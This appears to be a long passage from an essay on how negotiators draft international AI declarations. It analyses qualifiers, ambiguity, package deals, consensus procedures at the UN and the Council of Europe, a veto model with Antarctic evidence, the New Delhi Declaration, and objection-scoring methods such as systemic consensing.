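Adding a qualifier keeps a request in the text but reduces what a state has to do to satisfy it. In the Seoul annex, the leaders listed steps they "may" take, including sharing information about the capabilities, limitations and risks of models "as appropriate". Each government decides what is appropriate, so it can share nothing and still comply with the text.

A government that fears regulation wants the word "voluntary" even in a declaration that binds nobody, because drafters reuse sentences in later texts, some of which may be binding. Adding the word weakens the declaration mainly by stopping it from serving as a first step towards a requirement.

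In 2001 the UN General Assembly confirmed that "takes note of" and "notes" express neither approval nor disapproval (United Nations, *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"*, 2001). Drafters can therefore replace "supports" with "takes note of" to keep a subject in the text without saying whether the states approve of it. The Seoul leaders "welcome" their own statement on safety science but only "note" the safety commitments that AI companies had made. If they were following UN usage, they did not endorse those commitments.

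Qualifiers weaken a commitment most when drafters stack them. At the COP28 climate summit in 2023, states called on each other to contribute to "accelerating efforts towards the phase down of unabated coal power". As The New Republic pointed out, this only calls on countries to contribute to efforts, the efforts need only move towards a reduction, and the reduction covers only "unabated" coal, a term the negotiators left undefined. The Seoul leaders also stacked qualifiers when they expressed their "shared intent to take steps toward fostering" a common scientific understanding of AI safety.

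Verbs such as "consider" delay action, as Grist points out, because states agree only to think about the matter further. "Explore" has the same effect in the Call for Control. If no qualifier is weak enough, the chair can move the sentence into the preamble, which keeps it in the text for the state that wanted it but turns it from a request into an observation.

### Deliberate ambiguity

Sometimes drafters choose a phrase because two governments can read it differently. At the 2011 Durban climate talks, states disagreed about the legal form of a future deal. Biniaz changed the words "legal outcome" to "agreed outcome with legal force", and the US lead negotiator credited her with persuading India, according to RTCC, a climate news site.

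*Unconstructive Ambiguity in the Durban Climate Deal of COP 17* treats the new phrase as the chief example of how negotiators at Durban left fundamental questions unanswered. The criticism is fair, but the phrase helped win India's agreement to a new round of talks, which produced the Paris Agreement four years later. The ambiguity worked because the states had already planned another negotiation in which to settle what the phrase meant.

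The Camp David accords were less successful on their hardest issue, the future of the West Bank and Gaza. The parties agreed on a transitional regime and left the final arrangement to later talks. Quandt (2016), who had been on Carter's staff, writes that while the accords resolved the dispute between Egypt and Israel, this elaborate formula "has remained a dead letter". AI declarations are at greater risk of the same failure, because most do not set a date for settling what their vague terms mean.

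An ambiguous text may also be worse than a weak one for the people who act on it. A developer that reads "adequate testing" does not know what to do, and two governments can later accuse each other of bad faith even though each followed the text as it understood it. Biniaz herself sometimes recommends a more honest alternative. McMahon reports her telling an audience in Chicago that negotiators can reach agreement by "getting rid of terms and just explaining what you mean". If delegates cannot agree on "independent" testing, for instance, they might still agree on testing by people whom the developer does not employ.

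### Two routes to one goal: the Council of Europe's clause on companies

States that disagree about means can sometimes write down a common goal and let each government choose how to reach it. Environmental negotiators have done this for years to allow for differences in wealth and law. Columbia Law School's *Taking Account of National Circumstances in Environmental Instruments* (2017) compares the methods they used in three instruments, including the Paris Agreement.

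The Council of Europe's negotiators needed such a device for their AI convention. The first published draft, from 2022, covered both public bodies and private companies. By July 2023 the direct rules for companies were gone, and negotiators were arguing over whether the treaty should cover companies by default. The EU wanted an opt-out, under which the treaty would apply to companies unless a state exempted its own, while the United States wanted an opt-in, under which it would cover them only if a state chose to include them.

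A government can end up with the same result under both models, but an opt-out requires it to openly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty, while an opt-in lets it do nothing. Hoxtell found that avoiding a public exemption mattered to Washington, where Congress was still debating AI law and the Biden administration could do little beyond instructing federal agencies.

The talks stalled in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Most of these countries were only observers, but the Europeans wanted a treaty with global reach, so they had to take the threat seriously.

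By March the negotiators had agreed on a compromise. Every state that joins must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice when it ratifies. The Commission had insisted on the declaration, which gives outsiders at least a stated choice to check.

Commentators disagree about what to call this. Hoxtell writes that the opt-in approach prevailed, while Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, describes the second route as the opt-out that the United States had advocated. Neither label fits very well. A pure opt-in would let a state ignore its companies completely, which the treaty does not allow, but the treaty sets no minimum for "other appropriate measures".

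The treaty therefore lost its common standard for the companies that build most AI systems. Campaigners pointed out that most of the risks to human rights come from those companies. The EU could accept this because its AI Act already bound companies in its own market, so the loss mainly affected people elsewhere.

The United States did sign in September 2024. The Trump administration has since revoked the executive order that the American position was based on, and it opposes multilateral AI governance in general. The other parties still have the weaker clause. When a government offers its signature in exchange for permanent wording, drafters should consider that the next government may not value the bargain.

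### Package deals

A package deal is a set of clauses that states accept or reject together, so that a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Suppose state A values a clause on incident reports at +5 and a clause on access to computing power at −3, while state B values them at −3 and +5. If they negotiate the clauses one at a time, B blocks the first and A blocks the second. Together, the two clauses are worth +2 to each state, so both states accept them.

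The law of the sea conference depended on grouping issues into packages. To make progress on seabed mining, the committee's chairman defined a "mini-package" of three issues: the authority's policy on seabed resources, the system for exploiting them, and the creation and funding of an international mining enterprise. The mini-package then had to fit into a larger package that also covered institutions and the settlement of disputes.

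A package deal can lead states to adopt clauses that would never pass on their merits, and those clauses are hard to fix later without disturbing the rest of the deal. A state that cannot accept one part also has to reject the whole text. The United States voted against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, mainly because of its seabed mining rules, although it accepted much of the rest.

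Packages can also consist of deletions. In the Council of Europe talks, American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, partly so that China could not join without accepting limits on its own uses. The Commission had no mandate for that, and the Americans gave way. The Europeans gave way on covering companies. Hoxtell does not describe this as a trade, but it had the effect of one, because each side dropped a demand the other could not accept. This left gaps in the treaty's coverage of both national security and companies.

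A drafter who cares about content does better to trade one addition for another. A state that drops its proposal for independent testing might get stronger wording on incident reports in return. The chair must then keep several issues open at once, which is uncomfortable as a deadline approaches.

### Agreeing on a measure without its reasons

States can also agree on what to do and leave out why. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend it when people share an urgent practical problem but cannot resolve their disagreement soon. They were writing about people working on AI's present harms and those working on its long-term dangers, but they also cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example between states.

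Agreeing on a provision without stating the reasons for it works quite well for incident reporting. One government may want reports because it fears cyberattacks, another because it depends on foreign models and wants to know when they fail. Both can sign the same sentence as long as nobody insists on a preamble that explains it.

The disagreement comes back when somebody has to interpret the measure. In the 1992 UN climate convention, states agreed that developed countries should "take the lead" but, according to IISD's *Global Climate Change Governance*, not on whether the reason was past emissions or greater means. When a poor country becomes rich, it should take on more if the duty follows from means, but it can wait if the duty follows from past emissions. Similarly, governments that want incident reports for different reasons will disagree about which incidents count.

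### One testing clause through four drafts

The clause below is invented, and so are the three states that object to it. The "duties" are political, not legal.

| Draft | Clause | Objection met | Duty lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Governments will require developers to have frontier AI models independently tested before deployment, and will block any model that fails. | None yet | None |
| 2 | Governments call on developers to have frontier AI models independently tested before deployment, and to withhold any model that fails. | State A will not accept new regulation of its companies. | Governments no longer have to require tests or block models. |
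| 3 | Governments call on developers to test frontier AI models before deployment, with independent evaluation as appropriate, and to withhold any model that fails. | State B fears that outside testers will pass its companies' secrets to rivals. | Developers no longer need an outside tester. |
| 4 | Governments take note of developers' voluntary efforts to test frontier AI models, and encourage them to share good practice. | State C fears that the leading countries will set the pass mark and use it to keep its companies out of the market. | Developers no longer have to test before deployment or withhold a model that fails. |

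The first change is the largest because it moves the duty from governments to companies, but it may be unavoidable if State A is home to most of the developers. The second change is broader than it needed to be. State B was worried about leaks to rivals, and the chair could have addressed this by letting each government choose or license the testers in its own territory. "As appropriate" addresses it too, but also excuses every developer that does not want an outsider to look at its model.

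In the fourth draft the chair gave away something that nobody had asked for. State C objected to a pass mark set by others. It had no complaint about testing models before deployment. A chair who was running out of time reached for familiar wording about voluntary efforts, and the timing of the tests disappeared along with the pass mark. This fourth draft would have met the same objection:

> Governments call on developers to test frontier AI models before deployment, with independent evaluation as appropriate, to publish in advance which results would lead them to withhold a model, and to act accordingly.

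Developers, including State C's companies, could set their own pass marks. They could still choose easy ones, but they would have to do so in public.

Delegates comparing draft 4 with draft 3 may not notice the extra loss, because they are mostly checking whether the wording they objected to is gone. A chair can guard against this by keeping a separate list of who must do what by when, and crossing out an item only after a delegation objects to it.

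## Consensus as the absence of objection

A chair can reach consensus on a draft that some delegations dislike, as long as none of them formally objects. Much of the chair's work is therefore finding out in advance which delegations would object, to which paragraphs, and how firmly.

### How the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact

Chairs usually sound out delegations informally and then set a deadline for objections. They ask for objections once more in the meeting room, and afterwards states with reservations can put them on record. The General Assembly followed all of these steps in 2024 for the Global Digital Compact, in which states agreed to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI.

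The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia co-facilitated the talks on the Global Digital Compact. Before writing a zero draft, they circulated a possible structure and heard reactions from the G77 and China, the European Union, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and a group of small states, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. Chairs also consult delegations in private, where a delegation can admit which objections it would eventually drop.

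On Friday 12 July 2024 the facilitators put the third revision, Rev.3, under a silence procedure. Markovski (2024) reported on an internet governance mailing list that delegations had until 3 p.m. the following Tuesday to object. The Assembly had first used this procedure during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024). The procedure puts some pressure on mildly unhappy delegations not to object, because objecting means writing a letter.

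Despite the pressure, the EU, the G77, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all broke the silence, according to *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024). The EU and the G77 alone include most of the UN's members. The paper calls the facilitators' decision to try the silence procedure "diplomatically unwise".

The facilitators then softened some of the disputed wording. In Rev.4, they changed the Rev.3 statement that internet governance "must remain" global to "continue to be" global, as the DNS Research Federation noticed. They also inserted "voluntary" into a request for ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure, and deleted "especially in developing countries" from the same paragraph, according to Surasky (2024), who analyses UN negotiations on his blog.

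They put Rev.4 under silence on 27 August and announced two days later that it too had failed. Surasky names only six objectors this time: India, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. The disputed paragraphs included the one that created the AI panel and the Dialogue. Some objectors also wanted new wording, such as a ban on unilateral coercive measures, the UN's term for sanctions that countries impose without its approval. A failed silence procedure can still help a chair learn how many objectors are left and what they want.

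On 9 September the facilitators sent a revised text to the Assembly's president and left the remaining steps to him. The Compact was to be annexed to a larger agreement, the Pact for the Future, and states had broken silence on the Pact as well, according to IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024). The president circulated the whole package on 20 September, two days before the summit where leaders were due to adopt it.

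When the summit opened, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, said that "technically, we have nothing to adopt today" and asked for a postponement, according to TASS's *UNGA member countries adopt Pact for the Future, despite Russia's objection*. Failing that, he wanted to amend the Pact. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria sponsored the amendment with Russia, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). The new paragraph would have barred the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of states, a phrase from the UN Charter. It would also have asked the Secretary-General to look for duplicated work, including any caused by the Pact. Mexico's delegate complained that nobody had raised the amendment during the negotiations. He said that Mexico had also wanted changes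 but had let them go.

The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Under the Assembly's rules, two delegates may speak for such a motion and two against it, and the vote follows immediately. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7 with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) describes these as votes against the amendment, but the Assembly never voted on the amendment, the Pact or the Compact. The president asked whether he could consider the package adopted, and when nobody answered, he brought down his gavel to mark its adoption.

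Surasky calls the result a "false consensus" that nevertheless represents the will of 143 states, but votes for the motion are an imperfect measure of support for the Compact. A state could back the motion just to keep the summit on schedule, and a state that did not back it could still want the Compact. China, for example, abstained on the motion, and its foreign ministry welcomed the Compact the next day.

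Russia could have objected before the Assembly adopted the text. It probably kept quiet because an objection would have led to a vote, and it had just seen how few allies it had. Instead it distanced itself from the consensus, naming disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations in the UN's human rights work as its main concerns. In October the Assembly held a debate in which other states could record their reservations, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Political Declaration on Antimicrobial Resistance* reports.

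A reservation does not change the text, but the state that made it can point to it whenever someone quotes the text as agreed language. Russia disputed the Compact's wording on those grounds later that year.

### A model of support, standing aside and veto

Why would a state let through a text that it dislikes? Two mathematicians at Queensland University of Technology, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, treat this as a calculation. Each state can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it, and the proposal passes if nobody vetoes. A state's choice depends on these quantities:

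- *h* is how much the state favours the proposal. It is negative if the state opposes it.
- *Δ* is the cost of taking any public position, for or against.
- *c* is the additional cost of a veto, such as bad press.
- *b* is what the state gains from having anything pass at all, for instance a summit that does not end in failure.
- *L* is how much worse the state's future dealings with the others will be if it blocks.
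- *β* is the weight it puts on that future. It is higher if the state is patient and if another round of talks is likely.

Compared with standing aside, a veto brings an immediate gain of

> G = −h − Δ − c − b

and a discounted future loss of βL. The state vetoes when G > βL. It supports the proposal openly when h is greater than Δ, and in all other cases it stands aside.

The table below uses van Elteren and Kleshnina's illustrative costs (Δ = 0.5, c = 0.25, b = 0.5), which give G = −h − 1.25. The values of h and βL are invented.

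| h | G | βL | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.25 | 1 | Support | The state likes the text enough to back it in public. |
| 0.3 | −1.55 | 1 | Stand aside | The state likes the text, but not enough to take a public position. |
| −1 | −0.25 | 1 | Stand aside | The state dislikes the text, but blocking would cost it more than it gains today. |
| −2 | 0.75 | 1 | Stand aside | Blocking would pay today but cost more later. |
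| −2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Veto | Blocking pays even after the later cost. |

The first four states all look the same in the official record, which shows only that the text passed. The record can therefore only set limits on how much of the agreement was enthusiastic. Suppose a forum adopts ten texts. At least one state is known to have stood aside on two of them, and every state is known to have spoken in favour of three others. Between two and seven of the ten texts then passed with at least one state standing aside, and the record can't narrow that range.

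### How one state sets the limit

A chair can also avoid a veto by asking for less. In a second version of the model, a proposal makes demands of size x, from 0 for a text without any effect to 1 for the most demanding text on offer. An opposed state loses g × x if the proposal passes, and c now stands for the whole cost of a veto. It lets the proposal pass as long as

> x ≤ (b + c + βL) / g

The right-hand side is the largest demand that this state will let pass. The most demanding text that can pass is therefore

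> x* = min{1, the smallest of these limits across all states}

Three hypothetical states are negotiating a clause on testing frontier models. The first is home to most of the developers, so strict testing would burden it heavily. The second is a middle power with a few AI companies. The third is a developing country that worries about losing access to models. Each state gives the future a weight of β = 0.5 and expects a veto to reduce its payoff from later dealings by L = 2, so βL = 1.

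| State | g | b | c | βL | Largest demand it lets pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer state | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Middle power | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Developing state | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The strictest clause that can pass has a value of 0.3. If the chair proposed 0.5, the developer state would gain 10 × 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 3 from blocking it and lose only 1 later, so it would veto the clause. Inviting twenty more states like the middle power would not change the result.

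The developer state's limit also depends on its no-agreement outcome, meaning what it expects to happen if no text passes. So far it has expected little more than some bad feeling. But the other two states could announce that, without a common text, they will each write their own testing rules for every model sold in their markets. The developer state would then lose 10 in later dealings if it vetoed, which raises βL to 5 and its limit to 0.7. The strictest clause that can pass would rise to 0.6, because the developing state would now have the lowest limit. A chair who had spent months negotiating with the developer state would have to turn to the developing state instead.

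Failing to reach agreement can also become less harmful to the objector. If the developer state can get what it wants from a small group of its own, it may lose nothing later if the talks fail. Its limit then falls to 0.2, and the clause gets weaker for everyone. The United States may be in roughly this position on AI, since it has organized its own declarations with partners it chose.

A threat deters objections only if the objector believes it, and van Elteren and Kleshnina found that a flexible drafting process can make threats harder to believe. In their example, two states take turns proposing, a state loses 0.5 by vetoing, and each round counts for 0.8 as much as the one before. If a veto meant that the two would pass only empty texts from then on, each would tolerate demands of up to 0.5 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.9 to avoid it. But after an actual veto, the next proposer would do better with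 a modest text that demands 0.5, which the other would accept. Both states can foresee this, so the threat of empty texts fails. Similarly, if a chair answers every objection with a softer draft, delegations could learn that they lose little by objecting.

They also simulated pairs of learning programs that played the game for two million rounds, with a high chance after each round that another would follow. In one version the programs agreed in 95.1 per cent of the final rounds, but only 0.3 per cent of pairs had rules that neither program could gain by breaking in any situation. Most of the weaknesses were in how the programs would behave after a dispute, which they had hardly ever experienced. With more optimistic starting values, the programs agreed less often (76.6 per cent), but 38 to 39 per cent of pairs passed the same check. The simulations do not describe any real institution, but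 they are a reason not to treat a long run of agreed texts as proof that the participants could survive a serious quarrel.

### The Antarctic evidence

Van Elteren and Kleshnina looked for real cases in the Antarctic Treaty System, through which states have governed the continent by consensus for over sixty years. Any state with decision-making rights can block a measure at the annual meeting. Of 1,595 working papers submitted since 1991, the researchers could compare 366 that proposed to revise an existing arrangement or create a new one. States adopted 80 per cent of the 276 proposed revisions at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38 per cent of the 90 proposals for new arrangements.

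Adjusting for subject, period and the route a proposal took through the agenda reduces that gap from 42 percentage points to 28, with a 95 per cent interval of 17 to 41. The gap is much smaller when proposals are given more time. Among those with a clear later history, 97 per cent of revisions and 83 per cent of new proposals led to a measure within two meetings. After adjustment, this difference is about 10 points, and two other ways of matching the papers give smaller differences that could be zero. There is good evidence that new proposals take longer, but only weak evidence that they fail more often in the end.

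The meeting rarely refused new proposals outright, recording disagreement on only 7 per cent. Another 30 per cent were deferred or referred elsewhere, and the meeting agreed to a further 24 per cent without adopting a formal measure.

The emperor penguin is the clearest case. In 2022 the treaty's environmental committee could not recommend special protection for the species because one member did not support it. In 2025 China co-sponsored a revised plan for one penguin colony, which passed, but it still opposed protection for the whole species. Softening a proposal sometimes persuades objectors, but not always. Sponsors of a marine reserve in the Ross Sea revised their proposal until China and Russia accepted it in 2016. Sponsors of a proposal for East Antarctica cut it from seven areas to three, but it was still a draft in 2025.

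Under the model, one possible explanation for the gap is that a revision usually demands only a little more than states have already accepted, so it is more likely to stay below everyone's limit. But other factors could also contribute. The treaty system requires regular reviews of many plans, which produces many routine revisions, and new proposals may ask for more. Revisions also have an advantage because only arrangements that have already passed once can be revised. The researchers noticed the pattern while going through the records and did not test a prediction made in advance.

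The argument about the least willing state and the warning against reading enthusiasm into a record of consensus should both hold for any AI forum in which one participant can block the text, such as the G7 or the Bletchley summit. The preference for revisions also resembles AI negotiators' reuse of agreed language, although nobody seems to have counted how often new clauses fail in AI talks.

The percentages do not apply to AI summits. Antarctic parties meet every year with largely the same membership, while AI summits change their host, guest list and even their name, so a state that blocks one has less reason to fear consequences at the next. When an Antarctic revision fails, the old measure usually stays in force, whereas AI declarations create no such measures and drafters often start again with a new text. A state that objects in the General Assembly faces a vote, but at a summit with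 open endorsement it can decline to endorse the text.

A state also gives up less by letting a non-binding text through. In the model, that means a smaller g and a higher limit, so states might accept quite strong wording because they do not plan to follow it. This happens even with binding measures. States adopted Antarctic rules on tourism insurance in 2004, environmental liability in 2005 and tourist landings in 2009, and none has entered into force.

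### The law of the least ambitious program

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described the same limit in 1980, in a book on fisheries. If all the important parties must agree and they judge a measure purely on its own merits, they can adopt only what the least enthusiastic party will accept. He called this the "law of the least ambitious program".

Both conditions matter. The first doesn't apply to sponsors who can win a vote or are happy to proceed with a coalition. Most of the standard replies to Underdal challenge the second by proposing ways to give a reluctant state some reason to say yes other than the measure itself. The developer state from the example, with its limit of 0.3, can illustrate how much difference each could make.

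The other states can offer the objector a **side payment**, something it receives only if the text passes. An offer worth 2 to the developer state would raise b from 1 to 3 and its limit to 0.5. Such an offer could realistically win over a poor country, which may value access to computing power or expert evaluation of models. It is much harder to find something that the United States wants from the sponsors of an AI declaration and cannot get elsewhere.

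**Issue linkage.** Negotiators can offer a package deal that ties the clause to another subject on which the objector stands to gain. If the second subject is worth 3 to the developer state, its limit rises to 0.6. An advantage of linkage is that it requires no open payment. But every added subject brings its own opponents, and a state that did not object to testing may then have a reason to block the package.

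**Differentiated duties.** Drafters can set lighter duties for the states that find the text hardest to accept. If the developer state had to do only half as much as the others, g would fall from 10 to 5 and its limit would double to 0.6. Climate negotiators used this device to spare poor countries whose emissions were mostly low, so the early agreements could still cover the largest historical polluters. The device works badly for AI because the reluctant state may be the one whose companies build the models. A testing clause that sets lighter duties for that state misses most of what there is to test.

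A state that expects to need the others' cooperation later has more to lose from a veto. If the developer state gave the future a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, its limit would rise only slightly, to 0.38, because a veto does little damage to later dealings in this example. If it expected never to negotiate with these states again, its limit would drop to 0.2. A government that believes a lead in AI will soon be decisive may give very little weight to next year's summit.

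In Underdal's version, the least enthusiastic party sets the limit. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's, the party least willing to let the text pass sets it, and this can be a different state. Suppose a small country would lose 10 from a strict clause but depends on the sponsors so heavily that it would lose 8 in later dealings if it vetoed the text. With b and c both at 1, its limit is 1.0, and it lets any text through. A large country that would lose only 4 from the clause and nothing in later dealings from a veto (b = 0, c = 1, βL = 0) has a limit of 0.25. The chair will weaken the text for the large country, although the small one dislikes the clause far more.

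### Equal vetoes, unequal states

The legal scholar Richard Steinberg studied consensus decision-making at the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization. All members had an equal right to object, but he found that the consensus rule concealed the greater bargaining power of the largest ones.

A powerful state can get others to drop their objections without changing the consensus rule, as the United States and the European Community did at the end of the Uruguay Round of trade talks in the mid-1990s. They joined the new World Trade Organization and withdrew from the old GATT. A developing country that disliked the new package could in theory have stayed out, but it would have lost the access to the two largest markets that the old agreement guaranteed. In the model's terms, the big members had made everyone else's no-agreement outcome worse.

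Governments can also keep quiet for domestic reasons. Van Elteren and Kleshnina cite Novak's finding that European ministers sometimes avoid recording their opposition to a decision because they want to escape blame at home.

Few AI negotiators have publicly threatened anything as drastic as withdrawal from world trade rules. But a handful of states can grant or refuse valuable access to advanced chips and leading models. A small country that stays silent during an AI negotiation may be content, or it may have decided that objecting is not worth the trouble it would cause with a supplier. A chair who wants to know the reason should ask delegations in private, including the small ones.

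### The New Delhi Declaration

Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026, so it is useful evidence of what the most reluctant powers will accept.

Participants addressed security in two paragraphs headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they "recognize the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. They also recognise a voluntary platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and good practice. They do not ask any government or company to test a model, report an incident or hold back a release.

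The wording steers around nearly everything that the Trump administration had attacked in 2025:

| What US officials had attacked | What the New Delhi text has instead |
|---|---|
| "Burdensome regulations" | "Appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" |
| "Centralized control and global governance" | Voluntary platforms and networks, and respect for "national sovereignty" |
| Existential risk as an "ideological fixation" | "Potential security aspects", which participants want to understand better |

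The declaration never uses the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". It uses "voluntary" ten times and the neutral "take note of" six times. China had little to object to either, since the declaration mentions respect for national sovereignty and refers favorably to open-source AI and wider access to the technology.

Outsiders know little about how this wording came about. The best evidence is the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated to an EU working party on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final declaration. Apart from corrections to spelling and grammar, it matches the final text, including the paragraphs on security, so the drafters had settled the substance before the leaders arrived. The draft is marked "revised" in its cover note, which means there was at least one earlier version. Without that version,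 outsiders can't tell whether the United States asked for the voluntary language or India put it in to avoid a refusal.

Observers expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The text had hardly changed, so the organisers probably spent the extra day collecting endorsements, but this is a guess.

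The published counts of endorsers differ because countries kept joining:

| Count | Countries | Organisations | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88, on 21 February | 86 | 2 | First announcement |
| 89, on an Indian embassy's list | 87 | 2 | Bangladesh joined |
| 91, by 24 February | 89 | 2 | Costa Rica and Guatemala joined |
| 92, on the foreign ministry's list | 90 | 2 | Colombia apparently joined |

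The two organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The figures of 88 and 91 are therefore both correct for their dates as counts of countries and organisations combined.

The open list also means that New Delhi did not test for consensus in the formal sense. India needed each endorser to add its name. In one respect that is harder to get than silence, because a state that would have stood aside in the General Assembly does not appear on the list. The list shows which governments found the text acceptable, but not whether the others disliked it, had no instructions or never got round to answering.

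The endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel. Governments this hostile to each other can endorse the same text when it requires almost nothing of them, so the list is weak evidence that they agree about AI security.

An endorsement rule gives the host a choice that a consensus rule would not. In the three-state example, a host who wanted the developer state's signature would have to keep the text at or below 0.3, and perhaps lower, since signing is a greater commitment than staying silent. A host who could do without that signature could publish a text at 0.6. India chose the longer list of signatories, while France had published its Paris statement in 2025 without the United States.

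## Scoring objections to choose provisions

In a minimal-objection method, the chair asks every state to score its objection to each clause, then builds the text from the clauses that draw the least objection. The scores show how strongly each state objects, while consensus shows only whether any state blocks the text.

### Systemic consensing

Erich Visotschnig and Siegfried Schrotta began developing one such method, systemic consensing, with students in the Austrian city of Graz in 1982. They argue that resistance which people cannot express within a system ends up turning against it. The basic procedure has four steps:

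1. The participants collect as many options as they can.
2. They add a "passive option", under which nothing changes. For a declaration, this is "no text".
3. Each participant gives every option a resistance score from 0 (no objection) to 10 (unacceptable).
4. The facilitator adds up the scores and chooses the option with the lowest total.

Heinrich (2019), a consultant in Vienna, advises groups to keep revising and rescoring the proposals after the first count until they can't reduce resistance further.

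Subtracting every objection score from 10 gives ordinary score voting, in which people rate the options and the highest total wins. But asking for objections directs people's attention to what they could not accept.

A resistance score means little without the passive option's score for comparison. Heinrich drops any proposal that scores worse than the passive option's average. *Methode Systemisches Konsensieren*, from the Catholic diocese of Mainz, treats the passive option's score as a sign of whether the group wants any change. For states, the individual scores are more useful than the average. A state that gives a draft 5 will presumably sign it if it gives "no text" 7, and refuse if it gives "no text" 2.

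The most detailed account of the method's public use comes from Munderfing, a municipality in Upper Austria whose council adopted it for citizen participation in 2017. *Das Munderfinger Bürgerbeteiligungsmodell* (Berger 2019) describes two trials. In the first, a working group scored 12 proposals for a street where a planner expected more traffic, then held an ordinary vote for comparison. The mayor's proposal to wait and see won the vote with nine of 27 votes. A 30 km/h zone with a pavement scored best, with 75 per cent acceptance against 65 per cent for waiting, though only four people had voted for it. The group had no power to decide, and the town could still wait and keep the 30 km/h zone in reserve.

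The second trial was about which railway crossing to close. About 60 residents came to a meeting, and 42 of those affected scored the options anonymously. Two proposals reached about 60 per cent acceptance. The passive option, letting the council decide without them, got 4 per cent. The leading proposal turned out to be legally and technically unworkable, so the meeting recommended the runner-up, which had scored one percentage point lower. Berger reports that the mayor was surprised not to hear weeks of complaints in the pubs.

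Berger runs the firm that guided the process, and nobody tested what would have happened without it. The setting also helped, because if the town and the railway company had failed to agree, the provincial authority would have decided for them without regard to residents' wishes. Almost everyone therefore had a reason to prefer some agreement to none. In AI negotiations, no authority would impose a decision if the talks failed, and a government that is content with "no text" can give high objection scores to every other option.

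Resistance scores do not appear in accounts of the talks on the Global Digital Compact and the Council of Europe convention, or in what governments have published about the New Delhi Declaration. A chair may have kept such scores privately, but outsiders would probably never see them. The case for scoring the clauses of an AI declaration therefore rests on reasoning and on small groups such as Munderfing's.

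### Two variants

A clause can have a low total even when one state objects to it very strongly. The chair can guard against this by choosing the clauses whose highest score from any state is lowest. This is the minimum-maximum rule, whereas systemic consensing uses the minimum-total rule. It suits negotiations in which a single refusal would do serious damage.

The economist Dennis Mueller proposed voting by veto, in which nobody has to state a number. Each participant submits one proposal, and the organiser adds "no change" to the list. The participants then take turns, in random order, striking out one option each. There is one more option than participants, so exactly one remains.

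Each state can strike out the option it fears most, but no state can block every option, as it could under consensus. States also have a reason to write moderate proposals, because others will probably strike out one-sided ones. The method works best for choosing among complete drafts. Its main disadvantage is that a state uses up its only veto whether its objection is mild or severe.

### Choosing three clauses for five states

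Five invented states, A to E, have each scored how strongly they object to six clauses. The declaration can include only three, and a state refuses any text containing a clause it scores 7 or higher.

| Clause | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange of test methods | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Incident reporting | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
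| Independent pre-deployment testing | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 19 | 8 |
| Compute access for poorer states | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| Verified development limit | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 33 | 10 |

Under the minimum-total rule, the chair picks shared principles, exchange of test methods, and compute access. Compute access has a low total because four of the states hardly object to it, but State A gave it an objection score of 7 and refuses to sign because of it.

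Under the minimum-maximum rule, incident reporting replaces compute access. Its total objection score is higher (14 against 11), but no state scores it above 6, so all five sign.

Heinrich's cut-off would not have prevented A's refusal. If "no text" averaged 5, independent testing would pass easily at 3.8, although both A and B would refuse it. A chair who needs every signature has to compare each state's scores with that state's own limit.

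Ordinary consensus would also have led to the text with incident reporting, because its three clauses are the only ones nobody would block. But with scoring, the chair learns this in one round and also learns that B is close to refusing.

If states refuse to sign at a score of 6 instead of 7, B will no longer sign a text with incident reporting, and the only clauses all five states accept are shared principles and exchange of test methods. If the chair insists on a third clause, the options that lose the fewest signatures are incident reporting, which loses B, and compute access, which loses A. The scores don't measure which of these two signatures matters more.

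### Five weaknesses and what to do about them

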